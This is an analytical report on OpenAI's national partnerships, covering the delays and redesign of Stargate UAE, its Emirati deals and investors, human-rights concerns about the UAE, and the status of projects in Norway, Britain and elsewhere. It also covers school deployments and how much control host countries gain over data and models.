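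Work continued, though the companies took measures to protect their staff at the height of the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Four of Reuters' six sources said the UAE will probably spread the remaining capacity across a network of sites instead of building it all on one campus. Officials are also considering underground halls, defences against drones and missiles, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's. The sources expected the first phase to continue at its current site, with some extra protection.

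G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was continually reviewing the details. OpenAI reported "good progress". Neither company confirmed the redesign, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a new plan or how that plan would affect costs and dates.

The war exposed a weakness in building AI infrastructure in friendly countries. A data centre is a large, fixed target, and an American one near an American base gives an enemy two reasons to attack. Spreading the chips across more sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would make the security conditions that Washington and OpenAI impose harder to meet, because there would be more buildings to guard against theft and more places where inspectors have to account for the chips.

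The start date has slipped as well. By June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave it as before the end of the year instead of the third quarter. On 17 November, a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". By early December, there was no public sign that the first phase was running. A delay of a few months is normal for a project of this size and to be expected in wartime.

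### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, who then watched OpenAI and several Emirati organisations sign four agreements. Gulf News carries the state news agency's account:

- Government: Abu Dhabi will use OpenAI's models to help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
- Energy: the state oil company ADNOC will use the models across its operations, including investment and commercial decisions.
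- Investment: Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, find new ones and assess risks.
- Adoption: OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years promoting AI in government, business and education.

Inception42 is also a party to the ADNOC and Mubadala agreements. Under the five-year deal, it supplies consultants and AI expertise, while OpenAI supplies models and engineers. The two will build products for large Emirati organisations. G42 has therefore become OpenAI's main route to customers in the UAE as well as the builder of its data centre.

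The government project is called the Machine-Readable Government initiative. Officials first translate policies and regulations into a structured form that software can process. An AI system then assesses an application against these rules and cites the rule behind each assessment. An official remains accountable and makes the final decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, notes that the first pilot is already running on food imports, with Abu Dhabi's agriculture and food safety authority.

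Food imports are a sensible place to start. The rules on labels, ingredients and certificates are detailed and fairly objective, and an importer who gets a wrong answer can usually correct the paperwork. Linking each assessment to a rule also makes errors easier to find than if the model only gave a verdict. Translating the rules is more likely to cause problems, because a regulation may leave something to an inspector's judgement that a structured version has to settle. Officials under time pressure may also approve whatever the system recommends. The government has not published error rates, processing times or the share of recommendations that officials overrule. Without these figures, the pilot shows that the system works well enough to use, but it can't show whether the system makes better decisions.

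The models for both the food pilot and ADNOC run on chips inside the UAE. The state news agency calls the government's service OpenAI's "UAE inference residency" but does not link it to Stargate UAE, so the November agreements are not evidence that the new site is operating. They show that OpenAI could start serving the government without waiting for that site.

### Emirati money in OpenAI itself

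Around the same time, OpenAI was also seeking investment from the UAE. In October 2026 it was trying to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might invest as much as $10 billion. MGX already owned shares in OpenAI and in its rivals Anthropic and xAI. MGX's founding partners, G42 and Mubadala, are also parties to OpenAI's November agreements, G42 through Inception42.

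The round went less well than OpenAI had hoped. By 6 November the company had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* cited reports that the Emirati group would be the largest investor, with several billion dollars. A day later Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that MGX and SoftBank had both joined the first $11 billion, but did not say how much each had invested. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from early December that OpenAI had lowered its target to $20 billion at most and given investors more time to commit.

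Even $10 billion would buy only about 0.8% of OpenAI at that valuation, so this round alone would give the UAE almost no voting power. Its influence is more likely to come from OpenAI's need for cash. When other investors hesitate, it becomes harder for OpenAI to risk offending one that can commit billions, and this one belongs to a state that also hosts a data centre for OpenAI and buys its services. There is no evidence that the UAE has asked for favours in return. But if an Emirati agency misused OpenAI's models, the company would have to weigh a great deal of money against its principles.

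### Applying OpenAI's definition to the UAE

OpenAI described the program as "rooted in democratic values" in the announcement that introduced the UAE as its first partner, and wrote of building a "democratically powered AI network". The UAE is not democratic by the usual meaning of the word. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 18 points out of 100 in *Freedom in the World 2024* and classed it as "not free". The rulers of the seven emirates hold the highest executive, legislative and judicial power. Voters choose only half of a 40-member advisory council, and the rulers decide which citizens may vote. Foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, cannot vote.

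OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI needs a separate test because it concerns how people and governments use AI. Its first example is people's freedom to decide how they use and steer AI. People in the UAE can ask ChatGPT private questions, which has some value where the press is tightly controlled, but they have much less freedom to act on the answers. Emirati law punishes online criticism of the state, so a resident who used ChatGPT to write and publish such criticism could go to prison.

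The UAE most clearly fails the example about limits on government. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court convicted 53 activists and other dissidents in a mass trial and sentenced 43 of them to life in prison. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the trial as unfair. Many of the defendants had already spent a decade in prison after an earlier mass trial. The country has no legal opposition and no court that reliably rules against the security services, so nobody inside it can stop the government from using AI "to amass control".

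The government also has a record of digital surveillance. *The Million Dollar Dissident*, a 2016 report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, described links sent to the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor that would have installed Pegasus spyware on his phone, and concluded that the UAE government was probably behind them. A court later sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison, partly over his social media posts. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app, was an Emirati spying tool. The app's creators denied this. The Associated Press found that the app company's only registered shareholder was G42.

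These cases predate the agreement with OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that the UAE has used OpenAI's models to spy on anyone. But they show a willingness to monitor critics and a possible link to OpenAI's partner. Spyware can collect more messages than analysts have time to read, and language models would make such monitoring much cheaper by translating, summarising and sorting thousands of them.

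The evidence on OpenAI's remaining example, free competition, is mixed. Emirati customers can choose among several American suppliers, and MGX has invested in three competing AI companies. But G42, which the national security adviser controls, builds the campus and takes part in most of OpenAI's local business. This gives it an advantage that a private Emirati rival could hardly match.

OpenAI could reply that its definition applies to each use of AI, not to a whole political system. On that view, checking food imports with a human official in charge is acceptable even in an autocracy. This position is reasonable, but someone has to tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and that task falls almost entirely to OpenAI. The safeguards that the two governments announced for the campus cover the identity of customers and the movement of chips to third countries. They would not stop an approved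 Emirati agency from spying on Emiratis.

### Reasons to work with the UAE anyway

Supporters of the agreement can reasonably argue that it draws the UAE away from Chinese suppliers. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology. If the UAE had built its AI on Chinese systems instead, China would have gained influence over a rich and well-connected state, and Emiratis would have been no freer.

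The agreement doesn't fully explain this change, however. G42 sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove its Chinese equipment in 2024, a year before Stargate UAE, under pressure from Washington and in connection with Microsoft's investment. China may also have had few chips to offer. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. The argument would be stronger if independent inspectors confirmed that G42 and other state companies no longer use Chinese AI equipment, and if there were evidence that the UAE had a realistic Chinese offer in 2025. Evidence that Chinese companies had obtained chips or remote access through the UAE would undermine it.

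A more straightforward defence is that strategic alignment matters too, not only democracy. The UAE hosts American troops, invests heavily in the United States and has accepted American conditions on its chips. Iran attacked it in 2026 largely because of this relationship, so the alignment is real and has brought it harm. Democracies have often worked with friendly autocracies against a common opponent, and a coalition made up only of liberal democracies would lack much of the Gulf's energy and capital. If the UAE kept complying with the chip conditions even after a better Chinese offer, that would be good evidence for this defence.

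But this argument defends the partnership, not the "democratic" label. If the UAE belongs in the coalition because it sides with Washington, "US-aligned AI" would be a more accurate name. An aligned government can satisfy the United States just by keeping chips away from China, while a democratic standard would also require it to stop jailing its critics, or at least not to use AI to jail them.

The best argument for calling Stargate UAE "democratic" is that OpenAI keeps its models and runs the service, so its contracts can forbid certain uses and it can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. In February 2025, for example, it reported banning accounts, apparently from China, whose users had sought ChatGPT's help with a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no outside company that can cut it off, so OpenAI's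 presence could make abuse harder than it would be with many of the alternatives.

OpenAI would find it much harder to enforce its rules against the UAE than against a few anonymous accounts, which it can ban with little to lose. Suspending an Emirati ministry would put a $30 billion site, a five-year sales agreement and future investment at risk. Security services can also secretly run another company's model for their most sensitive work. The full terms of the agreements are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they restrict domestic surveillance.

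OpenAI could strengthen this defence by publishing the restrictions that apply to Emirati agencies and letting an independent auditor examine how those agencies use its models. The most convincing evidence would be OpenAI refusing a request from the Emirati government, or withdrawing a service from it, and accepting the commercial cost.

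## The other national agreements and what came of them

OpenAI's agreements outside the UAE range from data centres that would cost billions to a plan to help a science ministry with administrative work. They also differ in legal force. In a memorandum of understanding or a letter of intent, the parties say what they hope to do, and either can usually withdraw without paying. A lease or capacity contract obliges the customer to pay, so a developer can use it to borrow money for construction. Most national data-centre projects began with a memorandum or a letter of intent.

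| Country | Date | Counterpart | Promise | Binding on OpenAI? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | July 2025 | Nscale, Aker | 230 MW site with OpenAI as an early customer | No | Under construction, but Microsoft took the capacity OpenAI wanted |
| United Kingdom | July and September 2025 | Government; Nscale, Nvidia | Up to 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | No | On hold since April 2026 |
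| Australia | December 2025 | NEXTDC | A$7 billion campus in Sydney | No | First phase due in second half of 2027 |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Sur Energy | Up to 500 MW | No | Still a plan in January 2026 |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Government, Samsung, SK | Two data centres, starting at 20 MW | No | Still a plan in January 2026 |
| India | February 2026 | Tata Group | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | Unclear | Planned |
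| Germany | September 2025 | SAP, Delos Cloud | OpenAI's models for public agencies | Unclear | In preparation in January 2026 |
| Estonia | February 2025 | Government | ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools | Unclear | In use |
| Greece | September 2025 | Government and two nonprofits | School pilots and a start-up accelerator | No | Both under way |
| Ireland | By January 2026 | Government, Dogpatch Labs, Patch | Training for small firms and founders | Unclear | Announced |
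| Italy | By January 2026 | CDP Venture Capital, university rectors | Help for start-ups and universities | Unclear | Announced |
| Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago | By January 2026 | Governments | AI tools and training for education | Unclear | In use in Kazakhstan and Slovakia |
| Malta | May 2026 | Government | A free year of ChatGPT Plus after a course | Unclear | Agreed |
| Singapore | 2026 | Government | More than S$300 million from OpenAI and a laboratory | Unclear | Announced |
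| Chile | November 2026 | Science ministry | Explore uses of AI, training and help for start-ups | No | Work plan to follow |

### Norway

Stargate Norway was meant to be OpenAI's first data centre in Europe, at Narvik, a port inside the Arctic Circle with cheap, plentiful hydropower. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the data centre would start with 230 megawatts, might grow by another 290, and would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out their capacity, would design and build it, and expected to own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI said only that it welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees to buy capacity before it exists.

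The owners had promised money for only a small part of the site. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway* reports that they would each commit about $500 million to a first phase of 20 megawatts. They would have to raise far more to build the other 210 megawatts, and lenders would want a customer under contract.

In April 2026 it became clear that OpenAI would not be that customer. Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, reports that OpenAI had wanted about half of the capacity but could not agree on terms with Nscale, and that Microsoft took the capacity instead. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft will rent 30,000 more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at Narvik, on top of its earlier $6.2 billion commitment there. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate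 project hit the rocks?* reports that the rental starts in 2027. The 30,000 chips don't include whatever Microsoft had already rented, so they aren't the total for the site and can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 100,000.

OpenAI told CNBC that it was still "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get its computing there through Microsoft. It had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and capacity it uses this way counts towards that sum. This is a sensible saving for OpenAI, but it means that a different company holds the lease in Norway. In its January 2026 list of partners, OpenAI had said that the site would give universities access for research and support developers who work in Norwegian and Sámi. It is now unclear who would keep those promises.

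Construction has gone ahead regardless. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that the building firm Hent has contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts, has started work and plans to finish in 2027. Narvik is getting a large AI data centre, but later than OpenAI announced, and Hent's contracts so far cover less than half of the originally planned capacity. Fenstad still describes OpenAI as a customer, which may refer to its access through Microsoft.

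### The United Kingdom

The British project got less far. OpenAI and the government signed a memorandum in July 2025, and OpenAI labelled its commitments "non-binding". In September, to coincide with a state visit by President Trump, it added a data-centre partnership with Nscale and Nvidia. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs" (the chips most AI runs on) in early 2026 and might later take 31,000. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, that is 16 megawatts at first and about 60 later, much less than at Narvik. OpenAI wanted the capacity for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. The only location it named was Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, north-east England.

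OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) links the decision to cuts in OpenAI's spending plans before the company lists its shares. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found that nobody had applied for planning permission or begun building new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park.

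OpenAI's complaint about regulation was mainly about copyright. The government had planned an exemption letting AI developers train models on copyrighted works, but musicians and other artists objected, and in March 2026 it adopted a temporary position without the exemption. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to cite regulation when the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues. The complaint is also doubtful because OpenAI planned to run finished models in Britain, while the dispute was over how developers may train them, so the outcome would have had little direct effect on the site.

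Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, took the complaints more seriously. He called the worries about copyright and energy "real enough" but thought they were unlikely to fully explain the pause. He also pointed to the coming share listing and the rising cost of infrastructure, and suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for more support.

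In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the Stargate UK site (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A Chinese report on the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), gives more detail. Official records that the Guardian obtained showed no meeting between the local authority in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia met the regional authority that oversees the development, but only in February 2026, five months after the announcement. When the newspaper asked OpenAI about a visit, the company repeated its April statement. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside.

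Unnamed sources told the Guardian that the government rushed Nscale and OpenAI into a deal just before Trump's visit because it wanted a big announcement. One said the project was a government publicity exercise that never had a realistic chance. People involved in a failed project have reason to blame someone else, and a future tenant can leave site inspections to the developer. Even so, a company close to signing a lease would normally want to know when the site would get power and permits, and the local authorities would be an obvious place to ask.

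The government's investment figures were also weaker than they sounded. It had made the area an "AI Growth Zone" and promoted £30 billion of potential investment there. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption used a freedom of information request to find out where £20 billion of this came from. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the £20 billion was the responsible department's estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the group's report, adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone, and that no others were planned.

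### Australia, Argentina, South Korea and India

OpenAI's Australian partner is NEXTDC, a listed company that builds and runs data centres. The two signed a memorandum in December 2025 to plan, develop and operate a campus at Eastern Creek in western Sydney. NEXTDC (2025) expects to deliver the first phase in the second half of 2027 if it gets approval, and says the campus will handle sensitive work for government, defence and banks. TechInformed's *NEXTDC partners with OpenAI on Sydney AI campus* gives the campus's planned capacity as 550 megawatts, while Capital Brief's *NextDC confirms OpenAI partnership on $7.6b Sydney AI data centre build* says it could reach 650 megawatts and that OpenAI "intends" to be the first customer.

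The price of A$7 billion for 550 megawatts is about A$13 million a megawatt, or somewhat over US$8 million, which is low for a site full of AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the Stargate site at Milam, Texas, works out at about US$38 million a megawatt. The Australian figure therefore probably covers buildings, power and cooling but not the chips, which would cost several times as much. NEXTDC didn't say in its statement who would buy the chips. OpenAI's signature is therefore especially important, because few companies would order chips on that scale without a customer.

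NEXTDC has also had trouble getting power at M3, its Melbourne site. Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026) reports that NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts there from its forecast for the 2027 financial year after work on a power line stalled. The Sydney campus has its own grid connection and may not be affected, but the Melbourne delay shows that a developer can have customers and still lack the power to serve them.

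In Argentina, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a site of up to 500 megawatts, costing up to $25 billion. That works out to $50 million a megawatt, enough to cover the chips. Argentina has defaulted on its foreign debt several times, so anyone who borrows to build there will probably pay high interest. In January 2026 OpenAI still described the project in the future tense.

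South Korea has more to bargain with than most partners because Samsung and SK make memory chips, which OpenAI needs in huge numbers for its American sites. In October 2025, the two companies signed letters of intent to supply them. The plans for Korea itself were small at first, with two data centres starting at 20 megawatts. Korean industry could gain a great deal from the chip orders even if OpenAI never did much computing there.

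India is not on OpenAI's January list, but the following month OpenAI and the Tata Group announced plans for Tata's data-centre business to provide 100 megawatts of capacity in the country, which could later grow to a gigawatt. According to OpenAI, India and the United States have the most ChatGPT users, so the company has a commercial reason to want servers in India whatever the government does.

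OpenAI has signed a firmer contract in Malaysia, which isn't on the list either. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI made a multi-year agreement with the Australian developer Firmus for dedicated capacity at two sites there. This looks like an ordinary purchase of computing from a developer that could supply it. Evidently a country doesn't need a national partnership to get OpenAI's business, and Britain's partnership didn't secure it. The Malaysian sites may still be delayed, because two months after the agreement the US government began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia.

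### Energy, finance and the demand for announcements

High energy prices can't explain both European setbacks. Britain has some of the most expensive industrial electricity in the developed world, but Narvik has some of the cheapest in Europe. OpenAI's failure to sign there came to light within a week of the British pause.

A rough calculation also suggests that electricity prices matter less than OpenAI implied. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million a megawatt, an owner that spreads the cost over five years has to recover about $7.6 million a year. A megawatt of computers running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so even a very large price difference of $100 per megawatt-hour would add almost $0.9 million a year, or about 12% of the annual capital cost. That could easily decide between two similar sites, but it is less likely to rule out a small site that OpenAI wanted for sensitive British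 work, which can't move to Norway or Texas.

Getting connected to the grid may be a harder problem than the price of power, because high prices only reduce a data centre's profits, while a ten-year wait would make its chips obsolete before they were used. At Loughton in Essex, where Nscale is planning a £2 billion data centre, the expected date for grid power has slipped to the 2030s. Microsoft has ended its involvement there, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026), though Nscale says it remains committed. Even in Norway, Fenstad reports, Nscale is in the national grid operator's queue for several other sites, one of which would need a gigawatt.

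A financial explanation fits the two cases better. In April 2026, OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and still aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, Quartz reports. But it was about to show its accounts to stock-market investors, and every long lease adds to what it owes. It avoided a new obligation by using Microsoft's capacity in Norway. Nscale needed a tenant whose promise to pay would satisfy lenders, and Microsoft is a much safer tenant than OpenAI, which spends far more than it earns.

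OpenAI's later decisions suggest that it was choosing between sites rather than retreating from construction. Four months after it paused the British project, it signed the 20-year lease in Ohio for a campus hundreds of times larger than the first British phase, with Nvidia guaranteeing part of the capacity. A small foreign site with no guarantor is easy to cut when money is tight. The choice of Ohio is also consistent with the aim in OpenAI's 2025 security paper of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in the United States.

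Political demand helps explain why these projects were announced so early. A minister who announces a project with a famous company gets credit immediately, and OpenAI gets goodwill from a government whose rules it would like to change. Neither loses much if the project later shrinks. Governments could protect themselves by waiting for a signed lease and a date for the grid connection before they publish an investment figure. Some may knowingly accept the risk because an early announcement can attract other investors, but then they should say that the investment is only hoped for.

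### Government services in Germany

Like Stargate UK, OpenAI for Germany is meant to let public bodies use OpenAI's models for sensitive work without sending data abroad, but it needs far less new construction. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, the country's largest software company, already offers cloud services to public agencies from German data centres. In September 2025, the partners announced that Delos would make OpenAI's models available. SAP planned to expand to 4,000 AI chips, half as many as in the first phase of the British plan.

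SAP runs the service, so OpenAI doesn't have to lease a site, and the agencies can buy through a supplier they know. The drawback is that the agreement doesn't oblige any ministry to use the models, because OpenAI's partner is a company. The agreement's best test will be how many agencies pay for the service and keep paying.

SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, says in OpenAI's report that the solutions are "built in Germany, for Germany". This may be true of the applications, but OpenAI developed the models in the United States, and Delos runs on Microsoft's technology. Hosting the service in Germany still has legal advantages.

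### ChatGPT in schools

OpenAI has delivered more in education than in infrastructure. In Estonia it has put ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, into every secondary school. It announced the Estonian agreement in February 2025, more than two months before it launched OpenAI for Countries, and later counted it as part of the program. In Greece it works with the government and two nonprofits on a school pilot and teacher training, and says a new project will bring AI tools to classrooms nationwide.

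OpenAI reports that over 60% of Estonian teachers use ChatGPT Edu every week to plan lessons, grade and do creative work. That is high for a new tool and suggests that many teachers find it useful, but like the earlier figures from Kazakhstan and Slovakia, it does not measure learning.

That gap matters because students can use a chatbot a great deal and learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). In maths practice sessions, one group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did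 17% worse than the control group, while those who had received hints did about the same.

The researchers think many students used the ordinary chatbot to get answers without working them out. The experiment covered one school and one subject and used GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, so we can't conclude from it whether Estonian students are learning less. It does show that heavy use and good practice scores are poor evidence of learning, and that a tool's design can matter more than access to it.

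The study that OpenAI is running with the University of Tartu and Stanford should be more informative about Estonia, but if every secondary school has the tool, there is no comparable group of Estonian schools without it. Researchers can compare students who use it often with those who rarely do, but keen students may differ in many other ways. They can also compare exam results from before and after, though other things change from year to year. Countries that are still introducing ChatGPT Edu could get better evidence by randomly choosing which schools start first, which would cost little and give them a proper control group for a year. They would also have more reason to trust the results if OpenAI had no part in the analysis.

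Some of OpenAI's other national figures are even less informative about its agreements. Its January list includes more than 25 million monthly users in South Korea, over 6 million users in Italy and nearly one in five Argentines using ChatGPT every week. Most of these people presumably signed up on their own. Use in Germany grew nearly fivefold in a year when public agencies had not yet received the service from Delos. These figures show that ChatGPT is popular and that many governments are negotiating over a service their citizens already have.

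### Malta's free subscriptions

Malta offers a free year of ChatGPT Plus to citizens who complete an AI course. This goes further than school access, because it gives adults a product they would otherwise pay for. Malta is small enough to make this affordable. It has fewer than 600,000 people, and at $20 a month, a year's subscription for all of them would be worth about $140 million. The actual cost would be lower, since many people won't take the course and OpenAI spends less on most subscribers than it charges them. The same offer to everyone in Germany would be worth about $20 billion, or around two-fifths of OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026. So although Malta is a good place for a trial, the offer there is weak evidence of what OpenAI could give away in a large country.

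The condition makes the results harder to interpret, because people who finish a course on AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours and might have found better jobs or worked faster anyway. Comparing them with people who didn't take the course would therefore exaggerate the benefit. If the first courses were oversubscribed, Malta could draw lots for the places and compare the winners with those still waiting. The number of people who pay for a subscription in the second year would also suggest how useful they find the service.

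### Chile and Canada

The agreement with Chile commits its parties to less than any of the others do, and it includes no investment or purchase. Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, signed it in California on 17 November 2026, at a conference where Altman also spoke. According to Constantin, the two sides will explore how AI could help with the ministry's paperwork, and a joint team will set goals and write a first work plan. Chile already has a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so a memorandum with one ministry adds only a little to the government's existing work.

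Chile's modest agreement may still be sensible, because the country can test the technology on low-risk work before buying anything and has not published an investment figure that it may later have to explain. The US government also benefits, since the memorandum gives its export program an early example in Latin America. The Chilean government should be able to say within about a year whether the paperwork has become faster, if it measures how long the work takes now.

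OpenAI has not signed even a memorandum with Canada, where Osborne has been looking for data-centre partners. Canada has plenty of land and hydropower, but so did Norway, so a lease would be a better sign that a project will go ahead.

### Progress towards ten projects

Seven of OpenAI's national agreements, counting India's, involve new computing capacity, against its original goal of ten. There is clear evidence of construction for only two of the seven, in the UAE and Norway, and OpenAI is a direct customer only in the UAE. The British project is on hold. The projects in Australia, Argentina, South Korea and India were still being planned when the companies last described them in detail.

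A large data centre usually takes two years or more to build, and OpenAI for Countries was only 19 months old in December 2026, so an unfinished site is not necessarily a failure. The Australian site, for example, was never due before 2027. But the British and Norwegian projects ran into difficulty before construction time could matter, because OpenAI did not sign for the capacity. For the remaining projects, a signed contract for OpenAI to pay for computing would be much better evidence of progress than another memorandum.

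## How much control a partner country gains

OpenAI says governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us". *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, defines sovereignty broadly as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on. By that measure, a partner country that signs a contract for a data centre gains much more control over the building than over the AI that runs in it, and may have little say over the AI.

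| Layer | Who decides under the published terms | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | The host state, through permits and grid connections | Subsidies, power prices and what happens if OpenAI leaves |
| Chips | The US government licenses them and their owner assigns the capacity | Whether the host has a right to any of the capacity |
| Data | The customer may choose where to store it | Who holds the encryption keys and who may audit the operator |
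| Model weights | OpenAI | Any right to inspect them |
| Model behaviour | OpenAI, which can adapt it to local language, law and culture | The instructions given to government versions |
| Updates | OpenAI, though Washington can delay them | Notice periods and guaranteed versions |
| Switching off | OpenAI, Washington, the site's operator or the host state | Notice, compensation and any duty to resist an order |

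Governments have published some of their memoranda, but most of the contracts needed to fill in the last column are confidential. One of the most important unknowns is what happens to the chips if OpenAI leaves. Their owner could run a different model on them, subject to any American conditions on the site. In most of OpenAI's projects, the owner would be a private developer or cloud company, so the host government would need its own contract to use the chips.

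### Where the data sits and who can demand it

Data residency means keeping a customer's data in a chosen country. According to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025), eligible organisations can choose the region where their data is stored if they use ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. That list doesn't include personal plans, such as the ChatGPT Plus subscriptions that Malta offers its citizens.

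Storing data in a country is also different from processing it there. In October 2025, OpenAI announced British data residency together with an agreement with Britain's Ministry of Justice. TechRadar's *UK ChatGPT users will finally have a say* reports that 2,500 of the ministry's employees got ChatGPT Enterprise. Residency covers files, conversations and images "at rest", meaning while they are in storage. Workspace metadata, data that passes through connected outside services and some temporary processing may still leave the country. An official's question could therefore be stored in Britain but processed abroad. OpenAI's service for Abu Dhabi's government goes further, because the model runs on chips inside the UAE.

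Data processed entirely within a partner country may still be subject to American legal orders. Suppose a justice ministry keeps its court records in a data centre in its capital, run by an American company's local subsidiary. An American prosecutor investigating a bribery case could get a warrant for some of those records from a US judge and serve it on the parent company in the United States. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, the company must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. That includes the ministry's files if the parent can obtain them from its subsidiary. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant, for instance because disclosure would break the partner country's law, but an American judge decides. The judge can also forbid the company to tell the ministry about the warrant.

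Residency gives the ministry some control, because its own courts and regulators can act against the site, and the company may have to choose between breaking American law and breaking local law. But Lawfare notes that promises to store data in Europe can't override American companies' obligations under the CLOUD Act or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence gathering. *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, in the Financial Times, raises the same problem with OpenAI's pledge to support data sovereignty. In June 2025 Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened.

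The ministry could reduce the risk by holding the encryption keys itself, so that the company could hand over only unreadable files. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because the text has to be decrypted for a model to answer questions about it. Special hardware can protect the text while the model processes it, but the ministry then has to trust whoever designed that hardware and its software.

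A partner country could also choose a cloud that a domestic company owns and runs. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), describes two French examples. S3NS, owned mainly by the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, uses Microsoft's. The American supplier provides the software but doesn't run the service, which makes it much harder for a US court to reach the data. Delos, which will host OpenAI's models for German agencies, works in a similar way. For the most sensitive work, cloud companies also sell systems with no connection to their global networks.

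How much a government should spend on protecting its records depends on what they contain. A warrant concerns a particular investigation, so a school system may reasonably accept the risk. A trade ministry that negotiates with Washington has more to fear, mainly from secret intelligence requests. Strict residency rules also carry a risk. HFS Research, an analyst firm, points out that when Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain was hit in March 2026, customers whose residency rules tied them to that region couldn't switch to another. A government that insists on local storage therefore needs a second site, preferably in the same country.

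### What a country may change in the model

OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models even when they run in a partner's data centre, and under its 2025 security paper, no one may gain access to them without OpenAI's approval. Partners can't inspect or modify the underlying systems, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, so they can test a model's answers but can't look inside it for hidden behaviour.

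The one exception is the open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which it also offers through OpenAI for Countries, according to *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025). They are less capable than the OpenAI models whose weights it does not release.

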